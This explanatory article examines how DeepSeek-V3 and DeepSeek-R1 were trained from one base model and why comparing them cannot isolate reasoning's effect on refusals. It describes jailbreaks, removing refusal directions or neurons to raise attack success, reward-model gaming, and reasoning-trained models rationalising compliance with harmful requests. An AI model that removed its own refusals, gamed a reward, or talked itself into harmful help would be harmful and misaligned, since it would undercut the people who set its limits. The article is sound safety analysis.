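# DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1: what the two models share, and how much of their safety difference comes from reasoning

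## The two models and the comparison between them

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are large language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 is a chat model that answers almost immediately, while R1 is a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before answering. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) on 20 January 2025. The company published both models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so anyone with enough hardware can run and test them.

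Safety researchers often test DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 side by side. Both models come from the same pretrained network, but DeepSeek changed several things between V3 and R1, so if one refuses harmful requests less often than the other, the difference is not necessarily due to reasoning. "Reasoning" can also loosely refer to at least three of these changes.

### How developers make a model of this kind

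Training starts with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, which at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the same style. It has also learned a good deal of dangerous information from the text, and the developer has not yet trained it to decline requests.

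All later training is post-training. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good example answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives each token of the example a high probability. If the examples include polite refusals of harmful requests, the model picks up refusing in the same way that it picks up tone or layout.

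Reinforcement learning normally comes next. The model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can score answers to a maths problem with a known solution, but it cannot judge whether a letter of condolence is any good or whether a reply about medicines is dangerous. For those cases, developers train a reward model, a second network that scores the answers. Reward models can make mistakes, and the model being trained can drift towards answers that score well without being good.

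Rejection sampling connects the two methods. The developer generates several answers to each prompt, throws away those that fail some check, and uses the rest as SFT data. The choice of check matters a great deal because the next model will imitate the answers that pass.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. R1 puts this text between special markers, so a reader or a program can tell it apart from the answer. A chat model can also work through a problem in steps if the prompt asks for them, but R1's training made it reason at length by default.

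A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to help. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer that the model would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks present the request as fiction or role-play, while others disguise its wording or surround it with competing instructions. A model can be good at refusing plainly worded requests but bad at resisting jailbreaks, or the reverse.

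### Four models from one set of weights

The name "DeepSeek-V3" often covers both a base model and the chat model made from it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that describes the reasoning model, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep them apart: DeepSeek-V3-Base is the base model and DeepSeek-V3 is the chat model. With the two reasoning models added, the family looks like this:

```
DeepSeek-V3-Base       pretraining only
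 |
 |-- DeepSeek-V3       SFT, then reinforcement learning
 |                     (26 December 2024)
 |
 |-- DeepSeek-R1-Zero  reinforcement learning, no SFT
 |                     (January 2025)
 |
 `-- DeepSeek-R1       SFT and reinforcement learning, twice over
                       (20 January 2025)
```

According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token, and the company pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then applied conventional post-training to V3-Base to produce V3.

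R1-Zero was closer to an experiment. DeepSeek took V3-Base, skipped SFT, and rewarded the model for correct final answers to maths, coding and logic problems and for keeping its reasoning inside the markers. The reward did not cover how the model should reason. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew much longer. But its output was hard to read, and Guo and colleagues report that it mixed English and Chinese within a single answer and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. To keep the reasoning and fix these problems, they developed R1 with a longer pipeline that also trains for helpfulness and harmlessness.

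R1 and V3 both started from V3-Base, so the difference between their refusals doesn't show what adding reasoning to V3 would do. V3-Base had no safety training for R1's training to remove, and any refusals R1 gives come from its pretraining and its own post-training.

R1's training reuses some of V3's SFT data for tasks that need no long reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also describes distilling reasoning into V3 from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models", where distilling means training one model on the output of another. DeepSeek had released a preview called R1-Lite in November 2024 and evidently had R1-type models in house before V3 was finished, although V3 came out before R1. Because V3 has indirectly had some reasoning training too, a comparison of the two models is between one with some reasoning training and one with much more.

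DeepSeek also reused both names for updated checkpoints, V3-0324 in March 2025 and R1-0528 in May 2025, and a test of either update is not a test of the original model. The company has since superseded all four. The newest model on its release page is V4.1-Flash-1017, a 17 October 2026 update of the V4.1-Flash that DeepSeek (2026) introduced in September. Safety figures for the original V3 and R1 therefore do not describe DeepSeek's current models.

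### Why the shared base is attractive

In economics and epidemiology, a natural experiment occurs when events outside researchers' control lead to different treatment of groups that are otherwise alike. For example, if a school reform takes effect on only one side of a county line, researchers can compare the two sides almost as if they had designed a trial.

V3 and R1 look like a case of this kind. If R1 gave more harmful answers than another company's chat model, the cause might be reasoning, but it might equally be the number of parameters, the architecture, or how much dangerous chemistry each developer left in the pretraining text. None of these can explain a difference between V3 and R1, because the two models share all of them. They also share any accidents of the pretraining data. For instance, Guo and colleagues say that the web pages in the pretraining set contained many answers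 written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have absorbed some chatbot habits, perhaps including refusals, before post-training began. If so, both V3 and R1 inherited them.

An outside group that wanted two large models with identical pretraining could hardly afford to pretrain them, but DeepSeek released V3 and R1 for free. DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at the rental price it assumes. Post-training accounts for only 5,000 of those hours, less than 0.2%.

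Although post-training uses only a small share of the computing, it is where developers do most of their deliberate work on refusals, and it is where V3 and R1 differ. The shared base rules out many explanations for their safety difference, mostly ones about what a model knows, but none about what DeepSeek taught each model to do with that knowledge.

### Confounding, with invented numbers

If the county with the reform also hired better teachers that year, the school comparison can't show which change raised test scores. Teacher quality is then a confounder, which is something that varies along with the factor under study and also affects the outcome.

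The same problem arises with two hypothetical models, A and B, trained from one base model. A gets ordinary chat training and 10,000 safety examples. B gets reasoning training and only 2,000 safety examples, because its developer was short of time. A tester sends both models the same harmful requests and measures the unsafe rate, which is the share of answers that a judge labels harmful. The rate is 10% for A and 25% for B. How much of the 15-point gap comes from reasoning?

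The answer depends on the unsafe rates of two models that nobody built. Model C would have chat training and 2,000 safety examples, and model D would have reasoning training and 10,000. The table gives three sets of unsafe rates that all fit what the tester saw.

| Case | A: chat, 10,000 (measured) | B: reasoning, 2,000 (measured) | C: chat, 2,000 (never built) | D: reasoning, 10,000 (never built) | What reasoning training does |
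|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 25% | 10% | Nothing |
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 10% | 25% | Adds 15 points |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 40% | 5% | Removes 5 to 15 points |

The third case is the awkward one. Going from A to B by way of C, the gap splits into two steps:

$$B - A = (C - A) + (B - C) = 30 + (-15) = 15.$$

Cutting the safety data first adds 30 points, and reasoning training then removes 15. The reasoning model ends up 15 points higher and so looks less safe, even though reasoning training made it safer. In the other order, through D, reasoning training removes 5 points and cutting the safety data then adds 20. Even with all four numbers, there is no single "effect of reasoning", because its size depends on how much safety data accompanies the reasoning training.

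A model that differs from A or B in only one respect would help settle the question. Testing A and B on a hundred thousand more prompts would make the 10% and 25% figures very precise, but would leave C and D as unknown as before.

Comparing V3 and R1 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because their supervised data, reward models, rejection sampling and safety training also differ. Guo and colleagues' scores for several R1 checkpoints suggest how separately the model's qualities can change. Between the last intermediate checkpoint and the finished R1, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, while the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. The training in between mixed reasoning problems with general prompts, whose answers were scored by reward models, in some cases for harmlessness. A large part of what users notice in R1 therefore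 came from a stage that did little for its mathematics. The published scores for the intermediate checkpoints cover only capability, so they don't show whether refusals also changed at that stage. They probably did, given the harmlessness reward.

### Three meanings of "the effect of reasoning"

Even if someone built the missing models, they would still have to decide what to measure, because people use "the effect of reasoning" to mean different things.

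One is the effect of writing a chain of thought while answering, measured by comparing answers from the same weights with and without thinking. Reasoning might lead a model to identify a request as harmful and refuse it when it would otherwise have complied, or to comply with a request it would otherwise have refused. Researchers can study this on R1 alone by suppressing the chain of thought, which is called a thinking-off test. This is also the effect that matters to someone deciding whether to leave thinking on in a reasoning model they run.

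Another is the effect of reasoning training on the weights, which remains even when the model writes no chain of thought. For example, thousands of training steps that reward solving problems could make a model more inclined to treat any prompt as a problem to solve. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off can't detect this effect, because both conditions use the altered weights. Detecting it requires two models with the same base model and safety training but different reasoning training, and V3 and R1 only approximate such a pair.

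The last is the effect of the capability that reasoning adds. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and problem-solving, V3 scores 75.9 and R1 scores 84.0. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, V3 scores 59.1 and R1 scores 71.5. A more capable model can do more harm at the same refusal rate, because the answers it does give are better. Guo and colleagues warn that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous plans, such as instructions for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. Capability also affects the jailbreaks. A weak model may fail to decode a disguised request and return harmless nonsense, while a stronger one decodes it and then either answers or recognizes the trick. These effects are not specific to reasoning, since a chat model that reached the same scores through longer pretraining would pose much the same problem.

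The three effects can change a model's safety in different directions. Thinking might help R1 catch harmful requests, while its reasoning training might have made it more willing to comply and its added skill might have made each failure worse. Comparing one overall unsafe rate for V3 with one for R1 combines these effects with every difference in the models' safety training.

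## What the two models have in common

V3 and R1 were both trained from V3-Base, so they share everything determined by its pretraining. They also share a reinforcement learning algorithm and many of the same staff. Each shared feature rules out some explanations for a safety difference, but the algorithm and staff rule out fewer than one might expect.

### Architecture and pretraining data

V3-Base is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, whereas a conventional language model uses all of its parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes 61 layers, all but the first three of which have one shared expert that processes every token and 256 others, from which the router chooses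 the eight that best match the token.

V3 and R1 have the same capacity to store dangerous facts and recognize disguised requests. They also use the same amount of computation per token, although R1 uses more per answer because it writes more tokens. Post-training gives them different weights, which may also lead the router to choose different experts for a harmful request.

V3 and R1 use the same tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000. Some jailbreaks misspell or encode a dangerous word so that it reaches the model in unfamiliar pieces. Both models receive the same pieces, so if such a jailbreak works on only one of them, the tokenizer isn't the reason.

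The 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text are mostly English and Chinese, with a larger share of mathematics and code than DeepSeek used for its previous model. Both models were trained on the same chemistry texts and discussions of malware, and on the same small amount of text in less common languages. If R1 answers a dangerous chemistry question in more detail than V3, better pretraining data can't be the cause. Post-training could be, because it can also teach science. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1's reinforcement learning data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 46.5% of them on chemistry.

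V3-Base has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so neither model can have learned about a later jailbreak or safety test from pretraining, though post-training data can be newer. The pretraining data may include older tests, which would have reached both models. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a 10-gram with its evaluation questions, about six million of them in mathematics alone, but it acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases, and it doesn't say whether the filter covered safety tests.

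### Text from OpenAI's models

DeepSeek says the OpenAI-written answers in V3-Base's pretraining text came from ordinary web pages. It says it used only web pages and e-books, added no synthetic data (text written by a model), and did not intentionally include OpenAI's answers in the final "cooldown" phase of pretraining. People often post replies from OpenAI's chatbots online, and these chatbots decline harmful requests in a recognizable style, so the corpus probably contains some of their refusals.

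Outsiders can't count them, because DeepSeek has not released the corpus. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gives the company zero for explaining how it acquires training data. The DeepSeek statements quoted in the report are also hard to reconcile. One limits V3-Base's training data to web pages and e-books, while another mentions proprietary datasets from third parties, though it may describe DeepSeek's models in general.

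### Whether base models refuse

Models can learn to refuse harmful requests before post-training, contrary to what researchers used to assume. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to each of three small base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and counted the answers that opened with a common refusal phrase. On average the base models refused 48% of the requests, and the chat models made from them refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not declining everything.

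OpenAI's text may explain some of the refusals, but it can't explain all of them, because LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and some included claims that the model didn't understand or couldn't help, whereas Qwen and Gemma often sounded like chatbots.

The models also differed internally. The researchers averaged each model's activations (the numbers passing through the network) over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated their refusals, as it does in chat models, which suggests that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism. Removing it from the LLaMA 1 base model did not have this effect.

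Readers of the post objected that these might not be pure base models. Qwen2, the next generation of Qwen, was pretrained partly on synthetic text and instruction data, and Gemma 2's developers filtered out unsafe text. A follow-up test in the same discussion used Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant, and 100% when the prompt also described a helpful, polite AI assistant. A base model predicts what comes next, and a polite assistant in a transcript is likely to decline. Its refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the prompt, so a refusal rate for V3-Base would mean little without the prompt that produced it.

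More recently, in *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found refusals in other base models. On a set of harmful questions, Llama-3-8B refused 48.0%, Qwen-2.5-7B 35.2% and Mistral-7B 15.6%. The researchers then searched each network for a small group of neurons that could produce refusals by itself, and found groups that made up less than 1% of each model. Switching these off raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from between 33% and 48% to between 88% and 91%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. The search looked for neurons whose removal would make the model comply, so some effect was expected, but it also appeared on questions not used in the search.

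None of these studies tested V3-Base, which is far larger than any model they tested. V3-Base probably refuses some harmful requests, perhaps in OpenAI's style, when the prompt presents it as an assistant, because its corpus is recent and contains answers from OpenAI models. The safety appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* mentions the low rejection rates of "the base models of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3", but it uses "base models" to mean the finished V3 and R1 without DeepSeek's external filter, so those rates don't measure V3-Base.

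Experiments on pretraining data show how much a shared corpus can matter. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful text, rewrote some of it in safer contexts, and added refusal dialogues and moral education material. The success rate of attacks on their models fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests adding regular safety reflections during pretraining. Two variants of this method cut the attack success rate on the base model from 9.89% to 2.92% and 1.01%, before any SFT.

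V3 and R1 may have kept different amounts of whatever tendency V3-Base had to refuse harmful requests. V3's post-training might have strengthened it while R1's longer reinforcement learning weakened it, or the reverse. Yu and colleagues give some reason to expect such changes. As they trained Llama-3-8B to be safer, the overlap between the refusal neurons in consecutive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%. Separate searches of a single checkpoint found groups of refusal neurons that overlapped by only 26%, so a network seems to have several ways to produce a refusal.

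R1-Zero was trained without supervised fine-tuning or a reward for safety, so comparing it with V3-Base on the same prompts would show how reinforcement learning on reasoning problems changes the refusals a base model already has.

### GRPO

Both pipelines use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A reinforcement learning algorithm has to decide whether a given reward is good. A score of 0.6 is impressive if most answers to the prompt score 0.2, and poor if most score 0.9. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO instead generates a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the rest. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

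$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Take an invented example in which a prompt asks how to break into a neighbour's flat. The model writes four answers. The first declines and the other three give instructions. A safety reward scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is

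$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433.$$

The refusal's advantage is $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each of the other answers gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. If the developer had rewarded the model only for giving users what they ask for, the same four answers would have scored 0, 1, 1 and 1.

| Answer | Safety reward | Advantage | Compliance reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
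| 1: declines | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 2: gives instructions | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3: gives instructions | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4: gives instructions | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |

The prompt, the answers and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so the reward determines whether the model learns to refuse or comply.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A safety reward therefore can't teach a model to refuse a prompt that it never refuses. R1's training used groups of 16 answers. If a model refuses a prompt 1% of the time, about 15% of such groups will contain a refusal, but at Mistral-7B's base rate of 15.6%, about 93% will. The habits a model brings to reinforcement learning affect what it can learn there. V3 and R1 both went through SFT first, so those habits came partly from their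 different SFT data.

The advantage enters a larger formula, which both DeepSeek reports print:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip limits how far one update can push that ratio. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets a good answer become 11 times as likely before the clip applies. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed R1's changes without permanently tying it to its starting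 behavior. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives no values for these settings, so the shared formula may have worked differently for V3.

The amount of training and the prompts differed too. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million scored answers. R1's second round of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps. DeepSeek doesn't report a step count for V3, but all of V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 41,000 for R1. V3's prompts covered coding, maths, writing, role-play and question answering. R1-Zero trained on problems with answers that a program could check, and R1 trained on both checkable problems and general requests.

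*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that may make incorrect answers longer as training continues, and proposes a corrected version. The bias may affect both V3 and R1, but it may affect R1 more because R1 had far more GRPO training. This finding doesn't show that GRPO makes harmful answers more likely.

### The same laboratory

The reports don't establish whether DeepSeek applied the same safety rules to both models. For R1's safety reward model, answers were labelled safe or unsafe according to "predefined safety guidelines", which *DeepSeek-R1* does not reproduce. The paper lists 11 safety standards for the filter in DeepSeek's own service, but doesn't state that they guided training. V3's report mentions no safety guidelines in its description of post-training. R1 does reuse part of V3's SFT data, and its reward models draw on a similar mix of preference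 pairs and prompts.

There is better evidence that the staff overlapped. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits 31 people with data annotation, and all 31 names reappear among R1's contributors. R1's list doesn't give their roles, and its only information about data labelling is that Zhuoshu Li and Yu Wu led it. Some of the 31 may have labelled safety data for both models, while others may be listed because R1 builds on their work for V3. Even annotators who worked on both could have followed different instructions, since DeepSeek may have revised its guidelines between the two projects.

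## How the supervised training data differ

V3 and R1 both went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but with different examples and different learning rates. DeepSeek used an R1-type model to make some of V3's examples, and used V3 to make some of R1's.

### V3's 1.5 million examples

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes an SFT dataset of 1.5 million examples for V3. DeepSeek made the reasoning examples differently from the rest.

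For maths, competitive programming and logic puzzles, DeepSeek began with answers from an internal R1 model. These were accurate, but they were also too long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking. DeepSeek wanted the same accuracy in short, clear answers, so it first built an "expert" model for each domain, such as code or mathematics:

1. DeepSeek turned each problem into two training examples. One paired the problem with its original answer. The other paired it with the internal R1 model's answer and added a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) that asked for reflection and verification.
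2. It trained the expert on both kinds of example, then ran reinforcement learning. During this phase the expert wrote answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random, and its answers combined the two styles even without the system prompt.
3. After hundreds of steps, the expert had picked up R1's patterns. DeepSeek then used it to generate answers, and rejection sampling picked out the ones that went into V3's dataset.

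The report describes only the purpose of the check behind this last step, which was to keep R1's strengths in concise answers. For problems with a known solution, the check presumably included testing whether the final answer was right.

DeepSeek's earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the responses for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked their accuracy. If V3's SFT data contain refusals of harmful requests, they are probably among these responses, which would mean that V3 learned to refuse partly by imitating V2.5. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report doesn't break the 1.5 million SFT examples down by type.

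### R1's cold-start examples

R1 went through SFT twice. The first round used only a few thousand "cold-start" examples, which taught the model to write readable reasoning before reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company made these examples.

R1-Zero wrote several answers to each of several thousand reasoning prompts. DeepSeek kept the answers that were correct and readable. It used software to compare mathematical expressions, and rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek put these rewrites into prompts as examples for a language model to follow, and annotators checked the results. V3 also tidied the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question. It then wrote a readable solution to follow the reasoning, because R1-Zero's summaries gave only the final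 answer.

The annotators and V3 shaped the style of R1's reasoning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek says it chose this style mainly because users like it, and warns that it may lead to unwarranted trust. That warning also applies when R1 reasons about a harmful request, because a first-person remark about the law or the user's motives may reflect the style of the training examples as much as whatever determines the answer.

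After this SFT, DeepSeek ran the first round of reinforcement learning and used the resulting checkpoint to generate data for the second SFT round. It then went back to V3-Base and trained it on the new data, so R1 did not inherit the checkpoint's weights. If the first round of reinforcement learning made the checkpoint more or less willing to refuse, that change could reach R1 only through the checkpoint's filtered answers to reasoning problems.

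### R1's 804,745 examples

The second dataset is much larger. DeepSeek reports the number of examples in each domain and their average length, and the shares in the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
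| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22.1% | 5.9% |

The checkpoint generated several answers to each reasoning prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. A program could check many of the answers. For others, V3 compared the answer with a reference solution and labelled it correct or incorrect. The judging prompt that DeepSeek published has only these two labels and has no safety criterion. DeepSeek also dropped chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks.

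The general examples include writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. For these, DeepSeek followed V3's pipeline, reused part of V3's SFT dataset and added some software engineering tasks. For certain prompts, DeepSeek had V3 write a chain of thought before the answer, and annotators checked the output. Simple messages such as "hello" got no chain of thought.

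DeepSeek asked for thinking in short, conversational paragraphs, starting with who the user is and what they need, including unstated needs. This habit could help R1 notice a bad motive or make it more inclined to help. DeepSeek prints one general example, a request for a short poem, in which the chain of thought starts by restating the task as something the model needs to help the user do.

General prompts are 22.1% of the examples but only 5.9% of the tokens, because R1's maths and code examples are much longer. Which share matters more depends on how DeepSeek averaged the training loss, which it doesn't say. Maths and code supplied over 92% of the training signal if every token counted equally, or about 75% if every example did.

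Most of the examples also contain only one question and one answer. DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. It also means that few examples, if any, show an assistant that helps for several turns and then declines.

### Data passed in both directions

The two datasets are connected:

```
internal R1 model
   |
   |  answers to maths, code and logic problems
   v
expert models ---> V3's SFT data ---> V3
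                        |              |
                        |  part        |  rewrites reasoning,
                        |  reused      |  writes chains of thought,
                        v              v  judges answers
                       R1's SFT data ---> R1
```

V3 can't serve as a reasoning-free control for R1, because many of its examples come from experts that learned from R1's outputs.

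DeepSeek tested the effect of this kind of distillation, but on V2.5. It trained one version on short chains of thought and another on data from the expert models.

| Test | Measure | Short chains of thought | Data from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | Accuracy | 74.6% | 83.2% |
| | Average answer length | 769 tokens | 1,510 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Accuracy | 31.1% | 37.4% |
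| | Average answer length | 718 tokens | 783 tokens |

The expert data raised accuracy on both tests, neither of which measured safety. It also made the maths answers about twice as long and the programming answers 9% longer. DeepSeek says it adjusted the settings for V3 to balance accuracy against length, but it doesn't publish those settings, so the effect on V3 may have been larger or smaller.

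Even the longer answers are short compared with R1's, which averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a harder set of competition problems from 2024. V3 seems to have learned some of R1's habits of checking and reflection without most of the length. If those habits affect refusals, they may already have affected V3's, in which case the difference between V3 and R1 would understate the effect of reasoning training.

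The V3 training data that DeepSeek reused for R1 may matter more for safety because it includes general prompts. V2.5 generated the answers in V3's general data, so some of R1's training answers probably also came from V2.5. If the reused examples include refusals, V3 and R1 were trained on some of the same refusals.

V3 also generated many of the chains of thought in R1's supervised training data for general prompts. A harmful request usually looks more like a general prompt than a maths problem, so R1's thinking about such a request may come more from V3's examples than from the reasoning that R1-Zero developed through reinforcement learning. This is an inference, and R1's second round of reinforcement learning could have changed the pattern. If it is right, the usual account, in which V3 supplies the chat behavior and R1 adds the reasoning, is too simple.

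### A tenfold higher learning rate

DeepSeek also trained the two models with different settings. An epoch is one pass through the dataset.

| Setting | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Learning rate at the start | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
| Learning rate at the end | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Batch size | Not reported | 128 |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. In the simplest version, a step changes a weight $w$ to

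$$w - \eta g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with that weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. R1's rate started ten times as high as V3's, and its lowest value equals V3's highest.

An invented example with one weight shows what this could do. The weight starts at 0, the training examples pull it towards 1, and the gradient at each step is $w - 1$. After $n$ steps the weight is

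$$w_n = 1 - (1 - \eta)^n.$$

Twenty steps bring the weight to 0.18 at a learning rate of 0.01 and to 0.88 at a rate of 0.1. The model trained at the lower rate still behaves mostly as it did before training, while the other mostly follows the training examples.

If R1's SFT examples include few refusals, a high learning rate could erase more of any tendency to refuse that V3-Base had, but if they include many, it could teach refusal more thoroughly. So we can't tell from the learning rate alone whether SFT made R1 safer or less safe.

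How much supervised training changed each model in total also depends on the number of steps. With a batch size of 128, R1's second dataset takes about 6,300 steps per epoch, or between 12,600 and 18,900 steps over two to three epochs. V3 had nearly twice as many examples, but its number of steps can't be calculated without its batch size.

DeepSeek doesn't explain why it used a higher learning rate for R1. One possible reason is that long chains of thought are hard to learn. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on 20,480 maths problems with long chains of thought, at the same starting rate as R1. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at maths, but had gained little on some other tests and got worse at following instructions. Over eight epochs, most of these scores recovered and ended higher than they started. When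 the researchers doubled the rate, held it constant and trained for 16 epochs, performance fell on most tests, including maths. They didn't measure safety at different learning rates.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared learning rates for training reasoning models on safety examples. A rate of 0.000005 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning. At 0.000001, attacks succeeded substantially more often, and rates above 0.000005 led to more vulnerabilities and worse reasoning. The best rate is also the highest used in V3's supervised training and the lowest used in R1's, but this is weak evidence about either model, because DeepSeek's datasets are mostly not safety examples and V3-Base was not yet a reasoning model.

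The content of the examples may matter more than the learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares training a model on new answers with training it on its own answers to the same questions. The new answers were harmless but made the model less safe. Its own answers made it safer after one epoch and slightly less safe with more training, though still much safer than the new answers did. The training procedure was the same, so the difference came from the content or format of the answers. R1's long first-person reasoning was probably less familiar to V3-Base than V3's short answers, since the pretraining text already included chatbot replies. The finding applies only loosely here, because V3-Base had no safety training to lose.

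### What keeping only correct answers selects for

A refusal can't match the reference solution to a maths problem, so a filter that keeps only correct answers removes every refusal. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 prompts and answers 60% of the other 90 correctly. The filter drops the 10 refusals and 36 wrong answers and keeps 54 correct ones. If the model refuses a share $r$ of the prompts and gets a share $a$ of the rest right, the filter keeps a share

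$$(1 - r)\,a$$

of the answers, and none of them is a refusal, however large $r$ is.

The filter probably removed few refusals from R1's data, because maths and programming problems seldom give a model reason to refuse. It may still have affected safety indirectly. In all 626,933 reasoning examples in R1's SFT, the model works on the problem until it reaches an answer, and nothing in these examples limits that habit to maths and code. Only the general examples could teach R1 that some requests call for a different response, and only if they include refusals.

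This is an inference about R1, and DeepSeek published no test of it. V3's reasoning data also went through rejection sampling, so any such effect would differ between the two models only in degree. R1's examples were far longer than V3's, and reasoning problems may have made up a larger share of its dataset.

Ren and colleagues' experiment gives the idea some support. They, too, kept only correct answers, and they made a second version of the dataset with the same problems and final solutions but no chains of thought. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base on each version, then sent the models 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test. They counted an attack as successful if the judge model, GPT-4.1, gave the answer the highest harmfulness score.

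The attack success rate rose substantially in all three models after training with chains of thought. It rose much less after training on the solutions alone, although both kinds of training used only correct answers. That filter therefore can't explain most of the increase by itself. The long reasoning seems to matter, perhaps because it trains a model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse.

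The researchers also looked for "self-rationalization", in which a model justifies answering a request, for instance by deciding that it is educational. They found it in 67.3% of the 14B model's responses after training with chains of thought, in 31.0% after training without them, and in 6.3% before either. A program searched for certain kinds of phrase and flagged any response with more than two of them. Longer responses are more likely to contain such phrases, so length may explain part of the difference.

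V3's distilled examples fall between the two versions of the dataset, with some of R1's checking and reflection but in concise answers. The experiment suggests that these examples would have weakened V3's refusals less than R1's data weakened R1's. However, the maths datasets had no general examples, and the models were much smaller than V3-Base. R1's general data could have offset some or all of the effect. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct became less safe after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's SFT data, so the general data evidently didn't offset all of the effect in that model.

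### The missing number of refusals

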